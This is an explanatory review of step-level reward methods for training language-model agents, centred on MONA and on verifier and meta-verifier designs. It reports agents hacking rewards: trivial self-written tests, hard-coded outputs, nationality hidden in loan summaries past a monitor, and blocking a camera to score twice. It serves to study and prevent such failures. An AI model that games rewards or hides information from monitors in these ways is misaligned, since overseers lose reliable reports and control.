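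The rules don't show whether a command that breaks none of them was worth running. A policy could still learn to get around them by varying its commands slightly, as one of Cheng and colleagues' models did when it used near-synonyms to avoid a repetition check.

The stage scores are less formal than the use of Lean suggests. Language models translate the agent's plan into Lean, divide the work into stages, and judge any condition that code can't decide. Lean combines these judgments according to exact rules, but it guarantees only that the combination is correct. If a language model wrongly judges that a fix addresses the bug, the score can be wrong even though Lean applied the rules correctly.

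The researchers had a Claude model review 1,200 attempts from the training data, and it marked 4.8% of the 5,912 stage scores as wrong. They checked 180 of its verdicts on the annotations and disputed one. Even at this error rate, a policy could exploit the step judge by repeating one kind of error. The most common cause of error was that the record of the agent's work was too long for the judge to read in full, and a policy might learn to make its records longer.

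The stage scores also have the most influence when outcomes differ little between attempts. The method uses them only when all attempts at a task fail or at least three-quarters succeed. If all fail, every attempt has the same outcome score, so only the stage scores and penalties determine what training reinforces. A policy then gains by fooling the stage judge, even though high stage scores can never outweigh success.

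### Judges that must name the fault

For reasoning in ordinary language, developers still need a learned judge, but they can require it to justify its verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier has to point to the steps that lower the score. In training, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and a mathematician's score for the same proof.

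This reward had a loophole. For a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full marks by giving the right score and inventing the fault. *ProofVerifier* (2026) still leaves this open, because its model writes a long analysis of each proof but earns its reward only for the final verdict. Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

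reward = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the analysis

where the meta-verifier supplies the last term. An analysis whose faults are all imaginary now earns nothing, even if the score is right. On proofs held out of training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier provided both the training signal and this measurement, so some of the rise may come from analyses that exploit its mistakes.

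The meta-verifier doesn't catch errors that the verifier misses. It is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no faults, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Missed errors matter most when the verifier supplies a reward, because they raise a policy's reward, whereas false alarms lower it.

Checking the faults a verifier reports makes it practical to run the verifier on a proof many times. If a verifier detects a certain flaw in only 10% of its readings, and the readings are independent, the chance that all of 64 readings miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier also reports a nonexistent fault in 5% of its readings of a sound proof, only about 4% of sound proofs would get through 64 readings without a false report. A developer who rejects any proof with a reported fault therefore needs a way to dismiss false reports.

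Shao and colleagues used this approach to label new proofs for training the verifier. They collected several analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults those analyses reported. If it confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults in any analysis, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. They say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. Rahman and colleagues also found that repeated readings help. A majority vote over 16 readings matched their own marks on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single reading.

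If the verifier misses a flaw every time it reads a proof, the automatic procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier trains on that label. Human labels could correct this blind spot, provided the experts notice the flaw.

The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them, using the verifier as the judge:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes it as wrong and 0 if the model presents it as correct. This rewards the model for admitting errors that the verifier will find. But if the verifier misses the error, claiming that the proof is correct can earn 1, the same as a sound proof.

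Human experts graded the model's final proofs, which tests the verifier independently of its own scores. The model earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It chose each proof from a large search guided by repeated verification, and its proofs for fully solved problems had passed all 64 verification readings. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own work. A learned judge can therefore remain useful after a policy has trained against it, at least in mathematics and with many readings of each proof.

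## Stopping rewards from flowing back across steps

A more accurate judge leaves a policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but it doesn't change how much credit an early step gets for what happens later. In the club example, the digit cancellation beat an honest line because of that credit. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue that step scores alone don't stop a policy from learning multi-step hacks.

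They published their alternative, MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in January 2025. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training reinforces each step only for the score it gets at the time. To keep the agent's behavior from becoming short-sighted too, an overseer forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and this forecast counts towards the step's score. The researchers designed MONA to work even when overseers wouldn't recognize a hack.

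### Hacks within one step and across several

Farquhar and colleagues define a single-step reward hack as an undesired action that receives a high reward. A multi-step reward hack is an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to.

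The club's purchasing agent commits a multi-step hack when it defines "verified supplier" too loosely and then buys from unqualified suppliers. The loose definition lowers the score for that step, but the purchases score better than they would under a careful definition. Misquoting a price to get a purchase approved is a single-step hack. The classification also depends on where the steps end. If the overseer scored the definition and all the purchases together, the first hack would also be a single-step hack.

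MONA addresses only multi-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues consider more dangerous than single-step ones. An early step can undermine the overseer's judgment of later ones, or lead to situations that no overseer has seen before. A chain of steps can also do more damage than a single step.

### What each method maximizes

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action with the highest expected sum of the current reward and all later ones, after applying the discount factor γ to the later ones. Under MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

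G_t = r_t + A_t

where r_t is the reward for step t and A_t is the overseer's approval. MONA drops every later reward, as if γ were zero, and puts the overseer's forecast in their place.

Suppose the purchasing agent can either buy a projector at once or ask three suppliers for quotes. Asking for quotes earns no immediate reward, so an agent that learned from r_t alone would never do it. Under MONA, the overseer might give this step an approval of 0.8, because quotes usually save money. If buying at once earns a reward of 0.3 and an approval of 0.1, its total is 0.4, which is lower than the 0.8 for asking for quotes.

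In their post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a change in where the agent's foresight comes from. Ordinary training reinforces early steps that lead to high scores later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA rewards an early step only if the overseer expects it to be useful. To make that forecast, the overseer can ask the agent for an explanation, commission research or consult a language model, but must not base it on what the step actually led to.

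### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues state the advantage as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The diagram marks the agent's action and the rewards that count towards that action. The agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to one of those rewards. This means the agent could raise its score by influencing that thing.

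Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action a_t affects the current state s_t, which affects the next state, and so on up to any later step k:

a_t → s_t → s_{t+1} → … → s_k → r_k

Every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current step to the end of the task. Under MONA, only two paths end at something that counts:

a_t → s_t → r_t

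a_t → s_t → A_t

The agent's action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to a reward used to train that action. The agent therefore has a control incentive only over the current state, reward and approval. Even if it knows how to prepare an undetectable hack, training gives it no credit for doing so.

Each action still affects approval, so the agent has an incentive to make it look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval score. If the overseer waits to see how an action turned out, or estimates this from rollouts (trial continuations of the task), the agent can again gain by influencing what comes later. A later section covers such scores.

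### Three experiments with the same feedback

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback. The methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, an agent running Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's reward was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured the code's real quality with separate tests that the agent never saw.

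Suppose the agent's code would pass 60% of a demanding set of tests and all of a trivial set, and all the tests are valid and correct. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Leaving out the smaller terms, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the demanding tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while MONA credits both with 0.1.

The researchers ran each method ten times from different random starting points. After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This code got slightly more reward than code that sorted the list, because it was eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent settled on code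 that returned a fixed value. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did much better on those tests. For the sorting problem, it called Python's sorting function.

Both agents tried trivial tests during training, so a failure to discover the hack doesn't explain MONA's success. But MONA didn't reward thorough tests either, because the judge ignored coverage. The MONA agent's more varied tests probably reflect what Gemini had learned before the experiment. The same feedback would not have corrected a model that wrote trivial tests by habit.

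The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent first summarized an application, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The agent received a reward of 1 for a decision that matched the data and −1 for one that didn't. By design, nationality always predicted the matching decision, and cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

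The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, which was possible only if it used nationality, while the MONA agent scored close to 0.4. The monitor barely penalized either agent's summaries (less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1). To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the same decision as the correct one. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change. The ordinary agent's summaries must have carried information about nationality that the monitor missed. All five runs of each method showed this pattern.

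One accident suggests that the monitor's penalties didn't teach the ordinary agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still passed the information on without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary training can teach an agent to pass on hidden information than that penalties cause the hiding.

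The researchers also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions earned nearly as much as the ordinary agent's, so the reward depended mostly on the summary. Later, the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read summaries. Only the later strategy clearly fits the definition of a multi-step hack. MONA blocks both strategies because the reward comes at the decision step and never counts towards the summary.

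In the third experiment, an agent on a four-by-four grid has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the agent can normally score only once. But there are two boxes, and if the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with one of them, it can push both into the hole.

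Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results from the original team's released runs, in which neural networks learned this task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it hacked the reward 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA had an ideal overseer in these runs, because the team calculated the approval scores from a policy that already did the task correctly.

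Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many updates as an agent starting from scratch. So MONA can remove a multi-step hack that an agent has already learned, at least when the approval scores are this good.

### Mistakes about combinations of steps

In the test-writing experiment, the agent could earn a high total without any individual score being wrong. The trivial tests were valid and correct, and the code passed them. The failure came from combining the scores, so a judge that applied the same criteria more accurately would not have prevented it.

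In the toy model of plan choice, choosing step by step avoided errors on combinations of steps, but not errors on individual steps. MONA makes training work like step-by-step choice, so it has the same limit.

MONA also doesn't help the overseer notice a bad combination. It only keeps training from rewarding the agent for setting one up, so the agent can still learn to exploit one that is already in place. If the purchasing agent happens to write a loose definition of "verified supplier", the overseer may score purchases from unqualified suppliers too highly, and MONA will reinforce those purchases because the inflated scores arrive immediately.

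Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from proving that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. An agent might take the first part of a hack without looking ahead, simply because it looks like the best available step. They consider such an accident much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, since plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by chance. That seems reasonable for a plan with many unusual steps, but it is less reassuring when the first step is something agents often do anyway, such as writing a vague definition.

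An overseer can reduce the risk by reading the agent's earlier work before scoring a step. MONA allows this because it limits which rewards count, not what the overseer reads. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that learn through interaction, points out that a step score based only on the latest record can overlook earlier evidence that changes an action's value.

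### How long a step should be

A developer who uses MONA has to decide how much work counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that overseers can judge accurately, as long as the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage within it. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one message in a conversation or one request to a website. In a comment on their post, one of the researchers suggested that an agent operating a computer might take about a hundred small actions, such as clicks, in each step. The researcher would also let the overseer see a step's immediate result before scoring it, to avoid simple mistakes.

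The safe length depends on how capable the agent is. A weak agent may be unable to do much harm in an hour, whereas a strongly superhuman one might need only a moment. Farquhar and colleagues say this could severely constrain superhuman systems, but that the size of the constraint is uncertain.

Developers can also keep the steps short and let a few later rewards count. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. If M is the number of steps whose rewards count, the credit for step t is

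G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{M−1}r_{t+M−1} + A_{t+M−1}

With a window of M = 1 step, this method is MONA, and as M grows to cover the whole task, it approaches ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer's approval replaces all rewards from beyond the window. A discount factor alone doesn't cut off later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later still has about 35% of its original weight.

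When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the cutoff can still influence a step indirectly. Suppose the window covers two steps. The credit for step one includes the reward at step two, which depends on what the agent does there. That behavior depends in turn on training that counted the reward at step three. Farquhar and colleagues say this indirect influence is hard to predict, though probably milder than that of rewards that count directly.

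The researchers tested different values of M, the window length, in the camera task. Agents with longer windows blocked the camera more often. Those with very short windows sometimes failed to do the task, especially when the researchers added random errors to the approval scores. Even with large errors, some window length gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began to hack.

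The best window is long enough for the task but too short for the hack. The researchers could find it because they knew what the hack was and could count how often it happened. A developer worried about unknown hacks would have to choose a cautious window without knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes. If that hack takes fewer steps than the task needs, the overseer's forecasts have to make up for a window that is too short for the task.

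### What the method leaves open

MONA couldn't prevent one hack in the test-writing experiment. In some cases, the code the agent wrote in the second step recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. This hack needs no preparation in the first step, so limiting credit has no effect on it. The length penalty removed the incentive for it, since 200 extra characters deducted 0.4, nearly half of the reward for passing every test. MONA's good result on this task therefore depended partly on an ordinary correction to the reward.

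Hacks of this kind have become more common since the paper came out. Early in 2025, one of its authors wrote that serious reward hacking was rare in current systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes modern agents as often cheating, for example by hard-coding solutions to the tests that check their work. MONA does nothing to prevent this if writing a program counts as one step. It would be more relevant to something like the attack on Hugging Face, which took many steps.

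A trained model may also pursue goals that its training didn't reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that reasons about its own situation and chooses an action that commits its future selves to a long-term plan. MONA doesn't reward this, but an agent that scores well on individual steps might also be the kind that makes such plans. The incentive theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes what training rewards, not the goals the model learns.

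The experiments were small, and the researchers built them to make multi-step hacking easy to produce and measure. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each. In the programming task, Gemini was already too good at the problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers told the agent in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They think this prompt affected what the agent tried during training.

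The researchers also built an auction task in which two agents bid against each other repeatedly. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate but ended up bidding competitively, just as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to problems with the training set-up and report the task in an appendix. The result suggests that ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step hack that would increase reward, so the three main experiments can't show how often developers would need MONA's protection.

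### Evidence from larger models

Some 2026 experiments on language models are relevant to parts of MONA, though they don't test whether it prevents multi-step hacks. In *Breaking the Long Horizon* (November 2026), Xu, Hao and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to write long reports. They compared several attempts at each segment and reinforced an attempt only for its own score. A Gemini model scored how well each segment followed the outline, fitted the preceding text and addressed the question.

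On a research-report benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 35.61, compared with 34.16 when training used the sum of the segment scores and 33.42 when it used one score for the whole report. Human readers also preferred reports from segment-by-segment training to those from whole-report training. They didn't rank reports from the summed version, so the evidence comparing it with segment-by-segment training comes from the same Gemini model that supplied the training scores.

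Limiting credit to one segment therefore didn't reduce quality here, and probably improved it. But each task came with an outline, so the agent didn't have to do much of the planning it might otherwise have learned from later rewards. An agent that has to make its own plan would depend more on the overseer's forecasts.

Segment length also mattered. In a separate comparison, the benchmark score rose from 34.26 with two segments to 36.95 with six, then fell to 33.58 with ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that very short segments make a report less coherent. The drop in score is one reason not to make steps as short as possible, and the extra work of judging more steps is another.

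Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied hacking directly by training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid tasks that had a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one task, a supervisor was sometimes absent, and the agents learned to take a forbidden shortcut that then carried no penalty. Comparing individual actions taken from the same position, instead of whole attempts, made no difference.

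The researchers made credit more precise but didn't cut off later rewards, so this result isn't a failure of MONA. They explain that the agents never tried the safe route, so more precise credit had nothing to reinforce. MONA could face the same problem, since approval can't reinforce a good step that the agent never takes.

In another of their tasks, an agent is supposed to race a boat around a track but can earn reward by moving back and forth over one marked square. The models learned this as well. The trick earns reward every second move, so even a two-step window might be long enough to reinforce it. A short window works much better against hacks that take a long time to earn reward.

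Much of the research on agents for long tasks tries to make later rewards more useful for training. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, a single reward at the end of a long task gives very little information about each step. Researchers therefore look for better ways to trace that reward back to the steps that earned it, or train judges to score the steps directly. MONA allows direct scoring as long as the scores don't depend on outcomes, but it rules out tracing the final reward back to earlier steps.

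For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring rather than MONA. They advised developers to consider MONA once agents become capable enough to hide hacks, or earlier if even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They had tried more realistic tasks, but found it hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at the time. The core team has since moved on to other projects and invited others to test MONA on such tasks. Heath's 2026 follow-up used the same camera task. No AI company appears to have said publicly that it uses MONA to train a deployed model.

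## Step scores that are computed from outcomes

MONA works as intended only if the overseer scores each step without seeing what it led to. But human labels are expensive, so developers often compute step scores from final answers, which a program can check against a key. The result looks like process supervision because every step gets its own score, but each score depends on how the task turned out.

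### Scoring a step by what follows it

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) presented an early and widely copied method of this kind. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many of those completions reach the right answer.

The labels help models reach right answers. Training Mistral-7B with rewards from a PRM trained on them raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the PRM to choose among the trained model's solutions raised these figures to 89.1% and 43.5%.

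Researchers turn the number of successful rollouts into a label in different ways. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the share of rollouts that succeed as the PRM's training target. *ReARTeR* (2025) marks a step correct if more than half of its rollouts succeed, and *SCAN* (2025) does so if at least one succeeds. Eight rollouts per step is typical, and *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) also uses eight.

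Suppose a model working on the club problem writes, "There are 48 adults, so the children's share is 16/48 of the money." This is wrong because it compares the children with the adults instead of with all 64 members. In six of eight rollouts, the model corrects the fraction to 16/64 and reaches the correct answer of 50 dollars. In the other two, it keeps 16/48 and gives the children 66.67 dollars. The faulty line scores 0.75, and both of the pass-or-fail rules mark it correct.

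Now suppose another attempt begins with a sound line that leads to a longer calculation, and the model completes it correctly in only two of eight rollouts. That line scores 0.25, and the majority rule marks it wrong. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to prefer the faulty line.

*SCAN* attributes the problem to what the rollouts measure, which is how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes some of the overrating to reflection, a model's habit of rereading and correcting its own work. Stronger models may therefore overrate more steps, because they recover from more mistakes. Weak models have the reverse problem. *ReARTeR* points out that on hard questions all the rollouts often fail, so the labels can't show which step went wrong.

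Accepting a step after only one successful rollout is especially lenient. If a model recovers from a mistake 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight rollouts will succeed.

More rollouts would make the estimated success rate more precise, but they wouldn't reveal the error in the digit cancellation. The cancellation leaves the correct value, so nearly every rollout from that line reaches 50 dollars. The line's high score is accurate as a forecast of success, but its reasoning should score 0.

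This may be why Zhang and colleagues' PRM, trained on automatic labels from rollouts, was much worse than one trained on human labels at locating errors but slightly better at selecting right answers.

### Step rewards without step labels

Developers can also get step scores without running continuations. The simplest way is to copy the outcome label onto every step, so that every step in a solution with the right answer counts as correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that trains on outcome-based labels like these, and others that infer step rewards from indirect evidence.

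A more elaborate method appears in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It trains a language model as an outcome judge, but defines the judge's score for a solution y as a comparison of two probabilities:

r(y) = log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained writes y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model. Training raises r for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest.

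A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for each successive piece of text. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the outcome score splits into one term per line:

r(y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

If the model in training is twice as likely as the reference model to write a given line at that point, the line's reward is log 2, or 0.69. If it is half as likely, the reward is −0.69. The developer gets these step rewards without anyone labeling the steps.

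Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training data brought no further improvement, possibly because those labels also came from checking final answers and so added little information beyond the outcome labels.

PRIME trains a policy with such rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it derives them from outcome labels during the training run, scoring every token (a word or part of a word) in the latest batch of solutions. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) notes that the policy's updates use these scores directly.

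Fresh outcome labels should help against tricks that earn high step scores but produce wrong answers, such as the "Thank you." responses that ruined Cheng and colleagues' runs. They can't help against tricks that pass the answer check. For example, if solutions that cancel digits often end in the right answer, training makes the judge more likely to write the cancellation, which raises the reward for that line.

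### How much data each kind of feedback needs

If outcome labels can produce step scores, what do human step labels add? In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study this question mathematically. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of past attempts, each H steps long. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total reward for each attempt.

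Suppose the club has held three parties and scored each as a whole. A buffet in the hall scored 0.9, a barbecue in the hall scored 0.5, and a buffet in the park scored 0.6. If the venue and the food each add to the score separately, the buffet adds 0.4 more than the barbecue and the hall adds 0.3 more than the park. A barbecue in the park should therefore score 0.2, although the club has never tried it or scored a venue or type of food on its own.

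Jia and colleagues do the same on a larger scale, by finding the step rewards that best fit the observed totals. They prove that, with high probability, the error in predicting a new policy's average total is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × L / N)

where N is the number of attempts, L grows slowly with the number of reward functions under consideration, and C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. If C and L stay the same, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. This is what the researchers mean when they conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in length.

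The coverage term C limits what the theorem implies for language models. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular step there and how often the data contain that step in that situation. Suppose a task has ten decisions with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always takes the first option. C is 2 if a situation records only which decision comes next, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if it also records all the earlier choices.

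Text generation is like the second case, because the text so far contains every earlier choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as a step. Their theorem still holds, but the data it requires can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The theorem also covers only data collected in advance. For learners that gather data as they go, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that outcome feedback can require exponentially more data than feedback on each step.

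In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) considers a learner that must judge whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. Guo claims that learning this from outcomes takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning it from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The result would be compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows polynomial differences.

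However, Guo's argument doesn't establish this gap. It assumes that the models under study include two that give the same distribution of final answers but reason differently. This assumption is easy to satisfy, but it isn't enough for the proof. The proof uses a family of n models, each with extra errors at a different step, and the assumption doesn't guarantee that such a family exists.

The error bounds are also too close together to prove that step labels need fewer examples. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the bounds in the main text differ by a factor of about 1.5. Those in the appendix are even consistent with outcome labels needing fewer examples than step labels. Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, which doesn't fix the proof but is some evidence that step labels save data there.

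Both works concern how much data a learner needs, not how easily a policy can exploit the judge. Jia and colleagues define the outcome reward as the sum of the true step rewards. An answer key that gives full marks to a solution with a worthless step doesn't fit this definition, so their theorem doesn't cover the cases that matter most for reward hacking.

### The advantage function

Jia and colleagues also asked which step scores a developer should compute from rollouts. Their answer is the advantage function, which measures how much a step improves the expected result. Take any policy μ. Let V(s) be the average total reward that μ earns from situation s onward, and let Q(s, a) be the average if it first takes step a and then continues as usual. The advantage of the step is

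A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

When the only reward is 1 for a right answer, V and Q are success rates, and the advantage is how much the step changes the success rate.

Suppose a model that struggles with fractions solves the club problem 40% of the time. Its first two lines set up the problem and leave that rate unchanged. The digit cancellation then gives the correct value, 1/4, and from there the model always succeeds.

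| Line | Success rate afterwards (Q) | Advantage (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States the numbers | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2. Sets up 16/64 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3. Cancels the sixes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4. Takes a quarter of 200 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5. States the answer | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.8 | 0.6 |

For any solution the model writes, the advantages add up to the final result minus the success rate at the start (here, 1 − 0.4), because each line's gain begins where the previous one ended. The starting rate is the same for every attempt at a problem, so a policy that maximizes the total advantage also maximizes the outcome reward. Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this for any policy μ, even a poor one, and in this sense the advantage function is an optimal PRM.

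Methods such as *Math-Shepherd* use the success rates themselves as step scores, which lets padding raise the total. A filler line after line three would add another 1.0 to the total of Q but nothing to the total advantage. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the best possible total reward is at most one point, and maximizing the total of Q yields a policy at least one-third of a point worse than the best one. Using advantages instead removes one incentive to pad, provided the estimates are accurate.

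But an "optimal" PRM in this sense is optimal for earning the outcome reward, including by exploiting it. In the table, the one invalid line, the cancellation, gets all the credit. Crediting each line only with its own score helped when a judge of reasoning gave the cancellation a 0, but it doesn't help here because the cancellation's own score is 0.6.

### A frozen model brings the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when MONA's approval comes from a rollout. In the loan task, the agent summarized an application, then a model that was no longer being trained read the summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the agent's own later actions did not affect the reward for its summary.

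The agent quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too.

Two summaries written by an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning show such a difference in tone. The applicant earned 61,468 dollars a year and spent 61,113, which left 355. The agent mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but warned of an "extremely low margin" that needed careful consideration when it described her as English. The invented data always rewarded accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones.

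Freezing the second model prevented the agent from developing a code together with its future self, but the agent could still learn how the frozen model reacts. In terms of the incentive theorem, the rollout restored a path from the agent's action, through a later decision, to a reward that counted.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out *Math-Shepherd*'s way of scoring steps as a source of approval. A PRM trained once on rollout labels and then frozen is slightly different, since it scores each step without access to what follows. But if gloomy summaries of English applications led to rewarded decisions in its training data, it could learn to score such summaries highly, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to write them.

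Showing overseers the results could also help prevent some hacks. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a method that shows raters the simulated consequences of an assistant's response, to discourage the assistant from simply agreeing with users. This behavior is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address. Farquhar and colleagues would still prefer to improve the overseer's judgment in other ways, because feedback based on consequences can encourage multi-step hacks.

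### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. **The overseer's own plan.** The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves a step if it would help them do so. The agent can't benefit from plans that the overseer couldn't carry out, which makes this very restrictive.
2. **The overseer's forecast for the agent.** The overseer estimates how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so this allows more strategies. The researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
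3. **A stronger forecaster.** The overseer consults a research team or a prediction market. Traders might notice a coded nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that nobody wanted the reward earned that way.
4. **The overseer finishes the task.** The overseer completes it in a simulator or in reality, and the result determines the approval. The agent can gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack, as it did with the frozen model.
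5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulator.** With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the world that it leaves out.
6. **The agent finishes the task in reality.** If the overseer turns the actual rewards into approval by the usual calculation, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

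The first three use forecasts, and the others use observed results. A forecast can be unsafe even though it is made before the outcome. In the prediction market, for example, traders are paid for predicting the reward, so a more accurate market would better account for the reward gained by a hack. The overseer has to judge whether a step is good, not only whether it will score well.

Using results can correct an overseer who misjudges which steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval for a step equals the average reward an expert would earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But the guarantee concerns measured reward, so it doesn't rule out the agent earning some of that reward through a hack.

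The order of the list is based mostly on argument. The main MONA experiments used the overseer's forecast for the agent, and the frozen-model test resembles letting the overseer finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues left a systematic comparison to later work.

### Approval from a learned overseer

Heath began such a comparison in the camera task, where blocking the camera lets an agent score twice. Heath replaced the original runs' ideal overseer with two simple classifiers trained on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move was part of intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

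In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. In the other 88% or so, it did neither. With the ideal overseer, the agent did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

Training length probably explains much of the gap. The best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million. Heath's other runs had 768 to 3,072 steps, and Heath ran most configurations only once. None of the runs with learned approval showed substantial hacking, but Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hack back.

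A low hacking rate can also mislead, as an earlier result in the same task shows. When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval, agents avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval, but they had to look further ahead to learn the task at all.

One of Heath's classifiers also had the advantage of learning from examples of the hack. Developers often lack such examples because somebody has to identify the hack first, and MONA is meant to work against unknown hacks too. Heath didn't test approval from rollouts, in which either the overseer or the agent finishes the task, and lists both versions as future work.

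## Whether step judging only relocates the exploitable judge, and what it costs

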